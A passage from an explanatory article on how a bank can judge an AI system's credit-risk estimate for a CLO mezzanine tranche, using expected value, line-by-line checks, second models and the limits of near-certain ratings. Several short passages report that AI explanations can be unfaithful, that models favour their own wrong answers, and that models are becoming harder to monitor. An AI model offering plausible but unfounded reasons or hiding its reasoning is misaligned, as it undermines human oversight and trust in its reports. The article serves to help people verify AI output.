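# When a bank should act on an AI risk assessment it cannot fully verify

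## The decision and the example used throughout

Banks, investment funds and insurers buy claims on large pools of loans, and before buying a claim they need an estimate of how likely it is to lose money. These estimates used to come only from analysts, rating agencies and statistical models, but AI systems now supply them too. The system reads the deal's contracts, models its payments and returns an assessment containing a risk estimate, the reasons for it and any remaining doubts.

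The buyer usually has to decide before anyone can verify the assessment, that is, confirm it with evidence that does not depend on the system that made it. Some parts can be checked in a few days, but the central number cannot, because it is a probability that the instrument will fail at some point over several years. So the buyer must act on a figure that may well be better than its own staff's but may also be wrong in a way nobody has noticed.

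### How a pool of loans becomes tranches

A collateralised loan obligation, or CLO, is a company that exists only to own loans. It raises money from investors, buys loans to heavily indebted firms and passes the borrowers' payments on to the investors. *The Headline*, a market review by the law firm Dechert, puts US issuance at close to $230bn in the first half of 2026. According to Johnson's *Collateralized Loan Obligations (CLOs) Primer*, written for the association of US insurance supervisors, a CLO may hold loans to 100 or more companies across several industries, with an average credit rating of about single-B, well below investment grade.

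The CLO sells its debt in layers, called tranches, and the contract ranks them. On each payment date, cash from the pool goes to the senior tranche first, then to the lower tranches in order, and the equity holders get whatever is left. This is called the waterfall. Losses fall in the reverse order, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Structured finance then and now* (2019). The equity absorbs them first, the mezzanine tranches (usually rated BB to AA) take losses once the equity is gone, and the senior tranche loses last.

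Lower-ranking tranches pay investors more. The rating agency Egan-Jones (2026) reports an average spread over the benchmark interest rate of 1.3% for senior tranches and 3.5% for mezzanine ones. It also reports that the average cushion beneath each, known as subordination, is 37.1% for senior tranches and 14.7% for mezzanine. On a €400m pool, a 14.7% cushion absorbs about €59m of losses before the mezzanine holder loses any principal.

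The contract includes a safeguard called the overcollateralisation test, which compares the principal of the loans with the principal of the debt at each level of the ranking. Suppose €400m of loans back €340m of debt, counting the mezzanine tranche and everything above it, and the contract requires a ratio of at least 110%. The ratio starts at about 118%. If the loans fall below €374m, the test fails and cash meant for lower layers goes towards restoring the ratio instead. A failed test below the mezzanine tranche helps its holder by keeping cash in the deal, but a failed test above it can take away the holder's own interest.

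### Why the middle slice is hard to assess

A mezzanine tranche loses principal only if a great many loans default within a few years of each other. How many depends on what lenders recover from a failed borrower. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings, Anderberg, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. Leveraged Finance And BSL CLO Quarterly*, put expected recoveries on first-ranking loans in the low to mid 60s per cent, against a long-run average of 75% to 80%. If lenders recover 63%, about 40% of the pool has to default before losses use up a 14.7% cushion. At the older recovery rates the figure is somewhere between 59% and 74%. (This is rough arithmetic, since it leaves out the interest that the pool earns along the way.)

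Defaults on that scale would be almost impossible if each borrower defaulted independently. Among 200 equal loans, each with a 20% chance of defaulting over five years, about 40 would be expected to default, and the chance of 80 or more defaults would be below one in a billion. But suppose there is a 10% chance of a bad period in which each loan has a 45% chance of defaulting, and that otherwise the chance is about 17%. Each loan still has a 20% chance of defaulting overall, but the chance of 80 or more defaults is now about 9%. If the chance of a bad period rises to 20%, and the default probability in calm periods falls to about 14% to keep the overall chance at 20%, the chance of 80 or more defaults rises to about 19%. This roughly doubles the mezzanine holder's risk without changing any single loan's overall chance of default.

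The risk therefore depends mainly on how strongly defaults move together, which is hard to measure. BIS thought this was easier to measure for CLOs than for the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis, because corporate defaults have a long record. It also warned that the record might be misleading, because the share of these loans without maintenance covenants, the clauses that let a lender step in early, had risen from 20% in 2012 to 80% in 2018.

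Linked losses appeared in 2026. *CLOs Uncovered* (Wilches, Byrnes and colleagues, 2026), written for the asset manager PGIM, found that loans to software firms and others exposed to AI had fallen by about eight points on average, compared with two for the loan market as a whole. *Portfolio Analytics Wrap* (Wang, 2026) reported that only 11 of the 1,795 US CLOs in data compiled by the research firm Octus had failed an overcollateralisation test during the year, but most of the breaches came during a single selloff of software loans in February.

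There are also few defaults on which to fit a model. Anderberg and colleagues count 67 defaults of CLO tranches in thirty years. Of the 18,932 tranches from deals since 2010, 27 defaulted, and none of those was originally rated above BB.

A market price might offer a second opinion, but investors trade the safest layers most, and a particular mezzanine tranche may have no recent trade that resembles it. The headline of Tan (2026), *US BSL CLO BWIC hits $56bn led by triple-A supply*, illustrates this pattern for CLO bonds that holders put out for bids. The contracts are also long and differ from deal to deal. S&P Global's *Takeaways From the European Global ABS Conference* reports that investors at the 2026 industry conference were asking about terms such as how long a deal can extend and when borrowers may add unpaid interest to their debt.

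### What an AI system does with such a deal

The first step is to read the documents. The German central bank has tried language models on a related task, checking whether securities meet its eligibility criteria. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the evidence is scattered across the whole prospectus, in dozens of different conventions and sometimes in two languages. An earlier system at the bank marked up spans of text and needed many hand-labelled examples. The newer one uses a language model to generate the answers in several stages.

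The AI system then calculates the cash flows, using either existing software or code it writes itself. In each of many runs, it simulates a possible future for the economy, works out which loans default and when, sends the remaining cash down the waterfall according to the contract, and records whether the tranche receives what it is owed. A model from the American Academy of Actuaries uses 10,000 equally weighted scenarios, according to a letter on capital rules for insurers from AIMA, the fund managers' trade body. If the tranche falls short in 800 of 10,000 runs, the estimated probability of a shortfall is 8%. Unlike a plain simulation, an AI system can also add information such as which assumptions drive the result and what it failed to resolve.

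Reporting from 2026 shows institutions using such tools for related work. *Private credit's newest analyst works nights, not deals* (Raman Jones, 2026) reports that private credit managers use AI to monitor borrowers, line up loan tapes (the data files that list every loan in a pool) and model deals. EY's *Case study* (2026) describes a global bank using AI to review commercial loan documents, though a consultancy's case study is partly an advertisement. The news outlet CNA reported in June that banks had moved from virtual assistants to using AI for regulatory monitoring and credit underwriting, and that US examiners had begun asking them to map their use of AI in lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening.

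### The example

A bank is deciding whether to buy €20m of a mezzanine CLO tranche and hold it for five years. If the tranche performs, the bank gains €1.5m. If it is impaired, meaning it fails to pay as promised within the five years, the bank loses €8m. Both amounts scale with the size of the purchase.

The AI system estimates an 8% chance of impairment but reports that it could not determine how one clause in the contract diverts cash between the layers. The bank's analyst, who has worked on such deals for years, puts the chance at 20%. The offer closes before anyone can establish which estimate is more accurate.

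The numbers are invented but plausible. A gain of €1.5m on €20m is 1.5% a year, less than half the average mezzanine spread, so it is best read as the gain after the bank's own costs. Wilches and colleagues give past default rates of roughly 2% for BB tranches and 8% for single-B tranches on US deals from 2012 to 2018. The AI's probability fits the record of the weakest rated tranches. The analyst's is far above that record but could still be right, because the same article expects newer deals to do worse. It also reports that by May 2026 loans at market prices covered the average US BB tranche's claim with only about 5% to spare. PGIM prefers senior tranches and has an interest in saying so, but its report of thinner cushions is based on data.

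Let *p* be the chance of impairment. Buying has an expected value, in millions of euros, of

(1 − *p*) × 1.5 − *p* × 8 = 1.5 − 9.5*p*.

Declining a new purchase has a value of zero. Buying has the same expected value when (1 − *p*) × 1.5 = *p* × 8, which gives a break-even probability of *p* = 1.5 ÷ 9.5, or 15.8%. Buying is better on average below this probability, and declining is better above it. Each additional percentage point of risk reduces the expected value of buying by €95,000.

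| Estimate | Chance of impairment | Expected gain | Expected loss | Expected value of buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 8% | €1.38m | €0.64m | +€0.74m |
| Break-even | 15.8% | €1.26m | €1.26m | 0 |
| Analyst | 20% | €1.20m | €1.60m | −€0.40m |

The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the bank cannot act on both. If the analyst had said 14%, the estimates would still have been six percentage points apart, but an expected-value buyer should have made the same decision with either one.

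### Declining is also an act

Declining the tranche also needs to be justified, even if nobody can verify the assessment. If the AI's 8% is right, declining forgoes €0.74m on average, which is more than the €0.40m the bank loses on average by buying if the analyst is right. Wrongly declining feels less serious because the missed profit never appears in the accounts, while an €8m loss does and is attributed to a particular person.

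If the bank already owns the tranche, doing nothing keeps €20m at risk, so refusing to act on the AI's assessment is a decision to go on holding. Suppose the bank bought at face value and faces the same gain and loss over the next five years. On the analyst's pessimistic estimate of 20%, holding has an expected value of −€0.40m, so selling is better only if the bank can get more than 98% of face value. If the best bid is 97%, selling loses €0.60m for certain, and the bank should hold.

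For the new purchase the bank has four options:

- **Act.** Buy the full €20m.
- **Decline.** Buy nothing, and give up the income.
- **Act in part.** Buying €10m halves everything: the expected value is +€0.37m on the AI's figure and −€0.20m on the analyst's. The break-even stays at 15.8%, so a smaller purchase is no answer to the question of whose estimate to believe. What it does is cap the loss at €4m.
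- **Pay for more checking.** The bank might hire a lawyer to read the disputed clause, or commission a second model. This costs money and time, and the seller may not wait. On expected value alone, it is worth paying for only if some possible result would change what the bank does.

### Chance within a model, and doubt about the model

The 8% figure can be uncertain in two ways, which people often confuse. The first is ordinary chance. Even if the AI's model is exactly right, 8 in every 100 tranches like this one will fail, so a bank that holds one of the eight has not learned that the model was wrong. The probability and the expected value already account for this kind of uncertainty.

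Model uncertainty, by contrast, means not knowing which of several plausible models is right. In the 200-loan pool above, a one-in-ten chance of a bad period gave a 9% risk to the mezzanine holder, and a one-in-five chance gave 19%, which are very close to the AI's and the analyst's estimates. The two could agree about every borrower in the pool and still produce these different estimates because they assume different chances of a bad period. Simulating 10,000 scenarios, or even ten million, does not resolve this uncertainty, because it only makes the estimate more precise under the same assumptions.

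Model uncertainty contributes to model risk, the chance of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that a material amount of this risk can remain even after rigorous validation. The guidance does not cover generative AI.

The AI could not settle what the clause does with the cash, but a lawyer may be able to before the offer closes, because the contract already exists. No document can settle how often bad periods will come, since that depends on the future. If the correct reading of the clause pushes the estimate above 15.8%, there is no longer a case for buying on the AI's figure.

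## Checking the parts that can be checked

The 8% figure is the conclusion of a long assessment. Nobody can confirm it before the offer closes, but a buyer can confirm many of the claims that lead to it. The first step is to sort those claims by what would count as confirmation.

Some lines in the assessment are facts taken from documents, such as the ratio at which a test fails, and a reviewer can check them against the relevant contract clause. Others are calculations, which someone else can redo. Assumptions, such as how much lenders will recover from a failed borrower, come from outside the deal, so the reviewer compares them with outside data. Forecasts can't be checked until the outcome is known.

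### The example, line by line

Suppose the bank's tranche belongs to a €400m pool made up of the 200 equal loans from the earlier example. The AI's assessment might then contain the lines below. (As before, the numbers leave out the interest the pool earns.)

| Line in the assessment | Kind of claim | How to check it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pool holds €400m of loans, and €341m of debt ranks level with the tranche or above it | Document fact | Add up the loan tape and read the list of tranches | Errors in the loan tape itself |
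| The overcollateralisation test fails below 110% | Document fact | Read the clause and every definition it uses | Very little |
| One clause may divert cash between the layers | Document fact, unresolved | Ask a lawyer | The right reading, until the lawyer answers |
| The tranche loses principal once 80 loans default | Calculation | Redo the arithmetic | Nothing, given the inputs |
| The tranche falls short in 800 of 10,000 runs | Calculation | Run the same scenarios through a second model of the payments | Whether the scenarios resemble the future |
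| Lenders recover 63% | Assumption | Compare with published recoveries | Recoveries in the next bad period |
| A bad period has an 8.6% chance | Assumption | Compare with the history of defaults | Most of it |
| The tranche has an 8% chance of impairment | Forecast | None before the outcome | All of it |

The 80-loan figure takes a minute to confirm. Each loan is €2m, and a default costs the pool 37% of that, or €0.74m. Dividing the €59m cushion by €0.74m gives just under 80.

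The 800 runs take more work to check, because the payment code may contain a misreading of the contract. *A Computational Framework for Financial Structures* (2026) sets out a way to write financial structures as executable rules for dividing cash, so that an analyst can compare them on identical simulated inflows. The bank can apply this by having a colleague who has not seen the AI's code write the waterfall again from the contract and run it on the same 10,000 scenarios. Because the cash coming in is the same, any difference in the results must come from the rules. Before anyone pays a lawyer, the colleague can also run both readings of the disputed clause to see how much it could change the estimate.

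The recovery assumption passes its check because it falls within the range that S&P's analysts expect. It also matters little within that range. The estimate is about 8.4% at a 61% recovery rate and about 6.7% at 65%, both far below break-even. Even a 55% recovery rate raises the estimate only to 8.6%, because a bad period nearly always ruins the tranche anyway.

The chance of a bad period matters far more. The estimate moves almost one for one with it and reaches break-even when the chance is about 17%, or one five-year period in six. The analyst's 20% corresponds to a chance of about 21.5%. Historical records help little in estimating this chance, because thirty years contain only six separate five-year periods. Six calm periods in a row would happen 58% of the time on the AI's assumption and 23% on the analyst's, so even that record would not rule out either assumption.

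### How well models read financial documents

A bank with a few days cannot trace every line of an assessment, so it helps to know where AI systems tend to go wrong. The closest test on securities is *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, done for the German central bank. A team at Anhalt University of Applied Sciences had two language models decide from German prospectuses whether each security met six criteria, including ones on its currency, its coupon and whether it ranks below other debt. A security had to meet all six to be eligible. The test set held 285 annotated documents, 29% of them for ineligible securities.

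The two models correctly classified 82% and 84% of the documents, compared with 60% for the bank's earlier system. About one in ten of the securities they accepted was ineligible. The team calls this profile conservative because a single failed criterion is enough to reject a security, so many of the errors are rejections of eligible securities. That is fair, but the error rate among accepted securities is still too high to skip the human check.

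The models were also less accurate on ranking, which a mezzanine buyer cares about more than almost anything else in the contract. On eligible securities, they identified the type of instrument correctly at least 98% of the time but its ranking only 87% to 89% of the time. Ranking is harder because the system has to combine several passages with separate data about the issuer.

The researchers noticed that a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a security with a fixed principal amount passes that criterion even if the model extracts the wrong amount. They therefore scored the extracted values as well as the verdicts, and had the models return supporting text from the prospectus with each value. A bank can also ask for supporting text with each value, which makes it possible to trace a claim in seconds.

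Models make more errors on harder questions. In *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models 7,500 questions about US company filings. A third of the questions concerned one section of one filing, a third compared companies, and a third covered one company over several years.

| Type of question | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within one section | 57% | 92% |
| Comparing companies | 44% | 83% |
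| Following one company over time | 44% | 86% |

The marking counted incomplete answers as failures. On the single-section questions, GPT-5 with web search was fully correct 43% of the time, incomplete but factually sound 41%, and wrong 15%. Fin-R1, a finance-trained model, scored highest on those questions but scored only 3% on company comparisons.

The models often mixed up firms and years. One model found the right figures, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year. These scores also came from tests in which the researchers supplied the relevant passages. When the models relied on passages from a search tool, no score exceeded 27%, mainly because the search didn't find the evidence.

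All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger, so the percentages are out of date. The order of difficulty will probably last longer. Finding a passage and combining several passages are both harder than reading one. A CLO assessment requires a lot of combining, since a term may be defined in one document and amended in another, with its current value in a monthly report.

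An assessment can omit the most important clause in a contract even if all its citations are accurate, so tracing citations won't catch a failed search. A reviewer should also pick a few important terms in the contract and look for them in the assessment.

Reading the assessment through for mistakes is a weaker check than tracing it. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in financial documents, most of them Chinese. Human reviewers caught only 44% of the errors that required reasoning, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicts a later table. GPT-4o, now an old model, caught 57%, but only 28% of its flags for such errors were right.

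### Asking again, or asking another model

The easiest check is to run the system again, but agreement between runs is limited evidence that the assessment is right. Ten runs that all return about 8% come from the same model reading the same documents, and if the model misreads a clause once, it will probably misread it again.

Statisticians measure this problem with an effective sample size. For *k* answers whose errors have a correlation of ρ, it is

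*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) applies the formula to sets of eight answers to the same maths problem. The correlation between the marking program's errors was 0.53, so eight answers carried as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The experiment used a small model and measured marking errors, so the 0.53 can't be assumed to hold for credit risk. But the formula shows why extra runs stop helping. At that correlation, even a million runs would carry less information than two independent ones.

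A second model provides a more independent check, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A bank would naturally pick the two best models it can get, and those may be especially likely to make the same mistakes.

Another problem is that a model is not an independent reviewer of its own work, even in a fresh session with the source hidden. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), an experiment on medical image questions, six models judged wrong answers without being told which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each model was in general.

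The second model should come from another developer and should work from the documents without seeing the first model's answer. The reviewer can then check any clause on which the two models disagree. Agreement between them is some evidence that they are right, but much weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated analysts.

### Explanations as evidence

The bank can also ask the AI why it arrived at 8%. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the BIS, describes three common ways of explaining a model's output after the fact. SHAP divides the output among the inputs according to how much each one contributed. LIME changes the inputs slightly and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome.

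These methods have serious limits. The explanation may not match what the model did, and a small change in the data can produce a very different one. An explanation that fits one case may fail on a wider set. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and a misleading one can look plausible. *Position: Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that LIME's ranking of reasons varies significantly between repeated runs on the same input.

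Language models add a further difficulty because they write convincing reasons whether or not those reasons produced the answer. The same position paper cites controlled experiments in which a known feature biased 426 outputs and only one explanation acknowledged it. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access and found that the relevance and correctness of their answers were negatively correlated, with a rank correlation of −0.46. No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the factual correctness of its written answers. The reasoning that many models write before answering is also becoming a less dependable guide to how they reach the answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute found, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that recent models can solve harder problems without writing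 out the steps.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test close to the bank's situation. The researchers built two credit-scoring models from data on 39,239 consumer loans, then asked three language models to explain individual scores. When the prompt included the scoring model's real ranking of reasons, the language models copied it correctly in 2,999 of 3,000 answers. When they had to identify the top four reasons themselves, they named only 6% to 23% of the real ones. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would get about 17%. Giving the models two worked examples raised their range to 18% to 52%.

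If the AI explains its 8% estimate by pointing to low recoveries, the bank needs to know whether that reason came from the cash-flow model or is just what people usually write about CLOs. An explanation is most useful when it contains something to test. For example, if the AI says a 70% recovery rate would cut its estimate to about 1%, the bank can rerun the cash-flow model at 70% and check whether the result is close to 1%.

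Supervisors disagree about whether a bank may rely on a model it cannot explain well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would allow it in some cases, because banning a model that predicts much better than simpler ones would leave banks with worse estimates of their risks. They would restrict this to models with a clear and significant advantage and only a limited gap in explainability. Banks would also need safeguards, such as frequent tests of whether results are stable, human oversight, automatic cut-offs for extreme conditions and, for high-impact uses, readiness to stop using the model quickly. For models that set a bank's regulatory capital, they suggest tighter limits, perhaps allowing such models only for certain exposures.

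The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter about models bought from outside. A firm must not treat such a model as fit for purpose unless it fully understands it. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, gave a similar warning in 2001, saying that a black box a bank's own staff do not understand gives no confidence in the bank's default estimates. This is a good argument, because someone who does not know why a model produces its numbers cannot tell when conditions have changed enough to make it unreliable, and may find out only from the losses. Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have also pointed out that complex models do not always predict better, so a bank that accepts a model it does not understand may get no extra accuracy in return.

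A strict version of this rule would exclude much human judgment too. The analyst can give reasons for 20%, but nobody can show that those reasons produced the number. The permissive view has a bigger problem here because its main condition is almost impossible to meet. To show that a model is clearly better at rating CLO tranches, a bank would have to compare the model's forecasts with outcomes, and too few tranches have defaulted for that comparison. A bank can use hundreds of past deals to test how well the AI reads contracts and calculates payments, but it has no comparable way to justify a waiver for the 8%.

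### Signs of a failed check

Anyone who opens the cited source can spot some failures immediately, such as a clause that does not exist or concerns something else. In the test by Manrique and colleagues, only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong rule or invented. Those models had no documents to consult, so an AI that can read the contract should do better. It can still copy a figure accurately from the wrong place, such as last year's report or the terms of the tranche one level up.

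The bank can find other failures only by changing the input. Renaming the deal, reordering the files or rephrasing the request should not change the estimated risk. Language models' answers vary a little from run to run, so the bank should first repeat the identical request to learn the normal spread. If the estimates usually fall between 7% and 9%, and a new deal name produces 13%, the estimate depends on something other than the deal.

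An estimate can also fail a check by staying the same when an input changes. If someone raises the recovery rate from 63% to 70%, the cash-flow model gives about 1%. If the AI still reports 8%, its number did not come from that model. The clause is still unresolved if a second run omits the doubt about it or treats it as settled without new evidence.

A failed check also suggests errors in the lines that nobody checked. Suppose a reviewer traces 20 of the assessment's 60 citations, chosen at random, and finds three that do not support their claims. The other 40 probably contain about six more. Besides correcting the three, the bank should either trace the other 40 or stop relying on the numbers that depend on them.

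## How certain any assessment of a complex instrument can be

Even if the citations hold up, a second model reproduces the 800 failures in 10,000 runs, and a lawyer settles the disputed clause, the bank still has only a forecast. The available information and the amount of computing anyone can do limit how certain that forecast can be, whether it comes from the AI system, the analyst or a rating agency.

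### What near-certainty requires

Rating agencies give their top grade, AAA, to debt they expect to be repaid in almost any conditions. In *When AAA Satisfies Nothing*, Pollanen (2026) works out how good an assessor has to be before such a rating is believable.

A tranche counts as sound if it will not fail during the period, and π is the share of sound tranches in a class of candidates. The assessor approves a share *S* of the sound tranches and a share *F* of the unsound ones. Pollanen calls *S* ÷ *F* the discrimination ratio. At a ratio of 10, a sound tranche is ten times as likely to be approved as an unsound one; at 1, the two are equally likely to be approved, so approval carries no information about soundness.

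By Bayes' theorem, the share of approvals that turn out to be right is

π*S* ÷ (π*S* + (1 − π)*F*).

If this share has to be at least τ, the odds of being right, π*S* ÷ (1 − π)*F*, have to be at least τ ÷ (1 − τ). Rearranging gives

*S* ÷ *F* ≥ [τ ÷ (1 − τ)] × [(1 − π) ÷ π].

Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidate tranches are sound and the assessor approves 810 of them, or 90%. For 99% of all approvals to be correct, the assessor can approve only about eight of the 100 unsound tranches, or 8.2%. A sound tranche must therefore be about 11 times as likely to be approved as an unsound one. That ratio rises to 111 for 99.9% and 1,111 for 99.99%. At 99.99%, an assessor who still approves 90% of the sound tranches can wrongly approve only one tranche in about 12,000 candidates, some 1,200 of which are unsound.

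| Share of candidates that are sound | Ratio needed to be right 84.2% of the time | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8 | 149 | 1,499 | 14,999 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 99 | 999 | 9,999 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 1 | 10 | 101 |

The 84.2% column is the certainty the bank needs to buy the tranche, since the bank breaks even at a 15.8% chance of impairment. That is far less certainty than a AAA rating implies. A ratio below 1 means the bank could buy from the class without screening and still make money on average.

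### What credit models reach

Researchers usually grade credit models by AUC, the area under a curve that plots true approvals against false ones. It equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen sound borrower above a randomly chosen unsound one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Pollanen puts the AUC of published credit models between 0.80 and 0.90.

AUC describes the whole ranking, but near-certain approvals come only from the top of it. To estimate from the AUC how reliable those approvals can be, Pollanen assumes that the scores of sound and unsound instruments follow two bell curves of equal width. At an AUC of 0.90, the centres of the curves are 1.81 standard deviations apart. If the assessor sets the threshold so that only one unsound instrument in a thousand passes, about 10% of the sound ones pass, so a sound instrument is about 100 times as likely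 to pass as an unsound one.

When 90% of candidates are sound, a ratio of 100 is more than enough for 99% certainty but just too low for 99.9%. Reaching 99.99% would require a ratio eleven times as high. An AUC of 0.99 would give a ratio of 579 at the same false-approval rate, but the published models fall far short of that AUC.

### Theorem and calibration

The formula for the required ratio is a theorem, so no improvement in AI can change it. Pollanen also proves that the evidence sets a ceiling on the ratio. Each possible set of findings about a tranche is some number of times as common among sound tranches as among unsound ones. An assessor's ratio is an average of these factors over the approved tranches, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A better reader of the documents can get closer to the ceiling, but raising it requires new information, which another simulation on the same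 data doesn't provide.

The rest is calibration, the numbers Pollanen chose to represent real markets, and these are easier to dispute. One is a ceiling of 100 on the ratio, which Pollanen offers as a generous benchmark. But the bell curves that produced this figure put no limit on the ratio. An assessor with an AUC of 0.90 can reach 1,111 by approving only about one in 300 of the sound tranches.

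The figure of 100 makes more sense for ratings issued in bulk. Pollanen estimates that agencies gave AAA to between 5% and 10% of candidates before the crisis. If half the candidates were sound, the same curves give a ratio of about 100 at the 5% rate and about 50 at the 10% rate. This is a strong argument against near-certainty in bulk ratings, but it doesn't rule out near-certainty about a few exceptional deals.

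The proof also assumes overlap, meaning that no set of findings occurs only among sound tranches. This is reasonable for most structured debt, since failure depends on future conditions that cannot be learned from any document. The exception is a tranche whose terms nearly rule out failure. At a 63% recovery rate, every loan in the pool could default without using up the 37.1% cushion that Egan-Jones reports for the average senior CLO tranche. Pollanen allows for this kind of certainty, which comes from the contract and leaves less to predict. It still depends on the recovery rate, since at 55%, defaults on 82% of the pool would use up the cushion.

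### The ratings that failed

Before 2008, banks pooled mortgage bonds and similar debt into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), a category that includes CLOs. Many CDO tranches were rated AAA. Pollanen cites the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which recorded that about 83% of the 2006 mortgage-backed tranches given Moody's top grade were later downgraded. More than 80% of the top-rated CDO bonds ended up as junk, and lawsuits against the rating agencies followed.

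Pollanen takes 90% as the failure rate in the worst part of the market and calculates that the agencies' discrimination fell short of the 99.99% standard by a factor of about 90,000. That factor is less certain than it looks, because 90% is a round figure and counts downgrades to junk as failures. A AAA rating is a claim about repayment, and a downgrade is not a default. Using 80% instead gives a factor of about 40,000, which is still a complete failure.

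The base rate is a bigger problem. Pollanen infers from the downgrades that at most half of the candidates were sound, but that relies on knowing that the crisis happened. Someone rating a CDO in 2006 knew only that a crisis was possible. Suppose the chance of one was 10%, and that 80% of candidates would fail in a crisis and 1% otherwise. On average, about 91% of candidates would then be sound. The ratio needed for 99.99% certainty drops from about 10,000 to about 980. For 99.9% certainty it is about 98, which a good credit model might just achieve.

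This doesn't justify the AAA ratings, because a crisis hits most tranches at once. If nothing in the documents helps predict when a crisis will come, an approved tranche's chance of failing is at least the chance of a crisis times the tranche's chance of failing in one. If the chance of a crisis is one in ten, 99.99% certainty that an approved tranche won't fail requires its chance of failing in a crisis to be below one in a thousand. A model's success at ranking tranches in ordinary years is no evidence that the tranches it approves would fail this rarely in a crisis.

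Pollanen's illustrative calibration for today's CLOs assumes that about 40% of candidates are sound, which requires a ratio of about 15,000. Little evidence supports the 40% figure. No AAA CLO tranche has defaulted through loss of principal. S&P analysts counted 27 defaults among 18,932 CLO tranches since 2010, which, taken at face value, means that 99.86% are sound and a ratio of 14 is enough. That record overstates how many are sound, because newer tranches have had little time to fail and conditions were mostly good. Still, the two required ratios differ by a factor of about a thousand, so the conclusion about CLOs depends almost entirely on the share of candidates that are sound, which nobody has measured well.

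The clean record includes some close calls. Pollanen reports that the coverage ratio of AAA CLO tranches fell from 1.16 to 0.85 in the last crisis, which left even the safest layer short of collateral in early 2009. In June 2020, the AAA tranches of 12.5% of reporting CLOs failed S&P's model test. The tranches survived, but a buyer who saw only the final record would not know that some had come close to default.

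### How much depends on correlation

Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) showed that modest errors in the inputs can mean that a AAA-rated tranche has a substantial chance of default. A standard credit model shows why. Each borrower's score combines the state of the economy, which affects all borrowers, with the borrower's own luck, and the borrower defaults if the score falls below a cut-off. The correlation is the share of the score's variation that comes from the economy.

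The table keeps each loan's five-year chance of default at 20%, as in the 200-loan pool, and changes only the correlation. It assumes a very large pool and a 63% recovery rate.

| Correlation | Chance that over 40% of loans default, reaching the mezzanine tranche | Chance that over 60% default, reaching a tranche with a 22% cushion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 0.3 | 12.5% | 2.7% |

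Raising one hard-to-estimate input from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the mezzanine tranche about four times as risky and the safer tranche almost ninety times as risky. Pollanen cites factors of 10 to 100 for senior tranches from Coval and colleagues. The safer a tranche looks, the more its rating depends on that input.

More data from good years does not establish how likely extreme losses are. Pollanen proves that two distributions can match on any fixed number of averages and similar statistics, as closely as anyone likes, and still differ without limit on extreme events. In credit terms, two models can fit the same default history and give very different odds of a large group of loans all defaulting together.

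Pollanen wants agencies to report how the answer changes with the assumption. In an invented example, a tranche has a 99.99% chance of survival at the average historical correlation, 99.5% at the highest, and 65% under severe stress. The bank could ask its AI system for the same thing, especially how the estimate changes with the chance of a bad period, and would learn much more from that than from the 8% alone.

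### Bad loans that nobody can find

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody arranged the loans to deceive the buyer. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) showed in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that a seller who knows which assets are bad may be able to hide them where no feasible computation would find them.

"Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products" gives the example of a contract containing a 1,000-digit number. The contract pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of one of the number's factors. The seller knows the factors because they created the number by multiplying two others. Everyone else can read the whole contract but cannot work out what it is worth, because factoring a number that large is impractical.

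Nobody sells that contract, but a seller with many CDOs can do something similar:

1. The seller owns many groups of similar loans. Some groups are "lemons", whose loans will all default. Buyers know roughly how many lemon groups to expect, but only the seller knows which they are.
2. If the seller packs the loans into CDOs at random, the lemons spread out and the cushion in each CDO absorbs them.
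3. A dishonest seller instead puts extra lemons into some of the CDOs. It doesn't take many. Among 100 loans that each default half the time, more than 60 default in about 2% of cases. If ten of the 100 are lemons, the figure is about 12%.
4. To look for this, a buyer can draw a dot for each CDO and each loan group, with a line wherever a CDO holds a loan from the group. The rigged CDOs and the lemon groups have unusually many lines between them. Computer scientists call such a cluster a dense subgraph.
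5. The buyer can see every dot and line but doesn't know which groups are lemons. With 1,000 groups and 100 lemons, the number of possible sets of lemons has 140 digits.

A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every set for such clusters, which almost never arise by chance, and refuse the rigged deals. Actual buyers have limited computing power, so they need a faster method and may not have one.

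Rigging can cost buyers more than owning the lemons directly if the CDOs pay all or nothing. It costs them less with ordinary tranches, which lose money only on defaults beyond their cushion. With 100 loans in each group, random packing reduces the cost of the lemons to roughly a hundredth of the direct loss, while rigged packing reduces it to roughly a tenth.

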